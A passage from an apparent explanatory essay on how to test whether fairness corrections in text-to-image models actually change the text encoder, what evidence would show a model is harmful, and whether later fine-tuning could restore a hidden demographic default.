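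The direct test would compare the encoder's vectors for "a person", "a man" and "a woman" before and after training, using prompts outside the training list. Because training leaves the denoiser unchanged, a shift in those vectors would be interpretable. If training had changed both the encoder and the denoiser, the two changes could have cancelled out and left every picture the same, as in the example of the doubled numbers. The comparison would then also need to include how the denoiser responds to the vectors.

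Calling a model "harmful" is a claim about its effects on people, and it follows from neither of the others. A frozen model whose representation nobody has studied might do no harm through its proportions if the correction caught every prompt, while a model that researchers have examined and retrained might still produce women who are all dressed alike. Showing that a frozen model is harmful would require evidence of what users see on realistic prompts with the correction on, and of how many people run the model without it, as anyone with the weights can do. It would also require evidence that the pictures influence what viewers believe or how they treat others, which a count of faces doesn't measure.

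Users of a fine-tuned model can't switch the correction off, but they can train the model further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which builds on Kumar and colleagues' work, distinguishes what a network computes from how it computes it, and argues that the latter affects which further changes are achievable. If a fairness correction only hides the old default without removing it, training on somebody's holiday photographs might bring it back. One could test this by training the corrected model on pictures unrelated to the correction and then repeating the demographic count.
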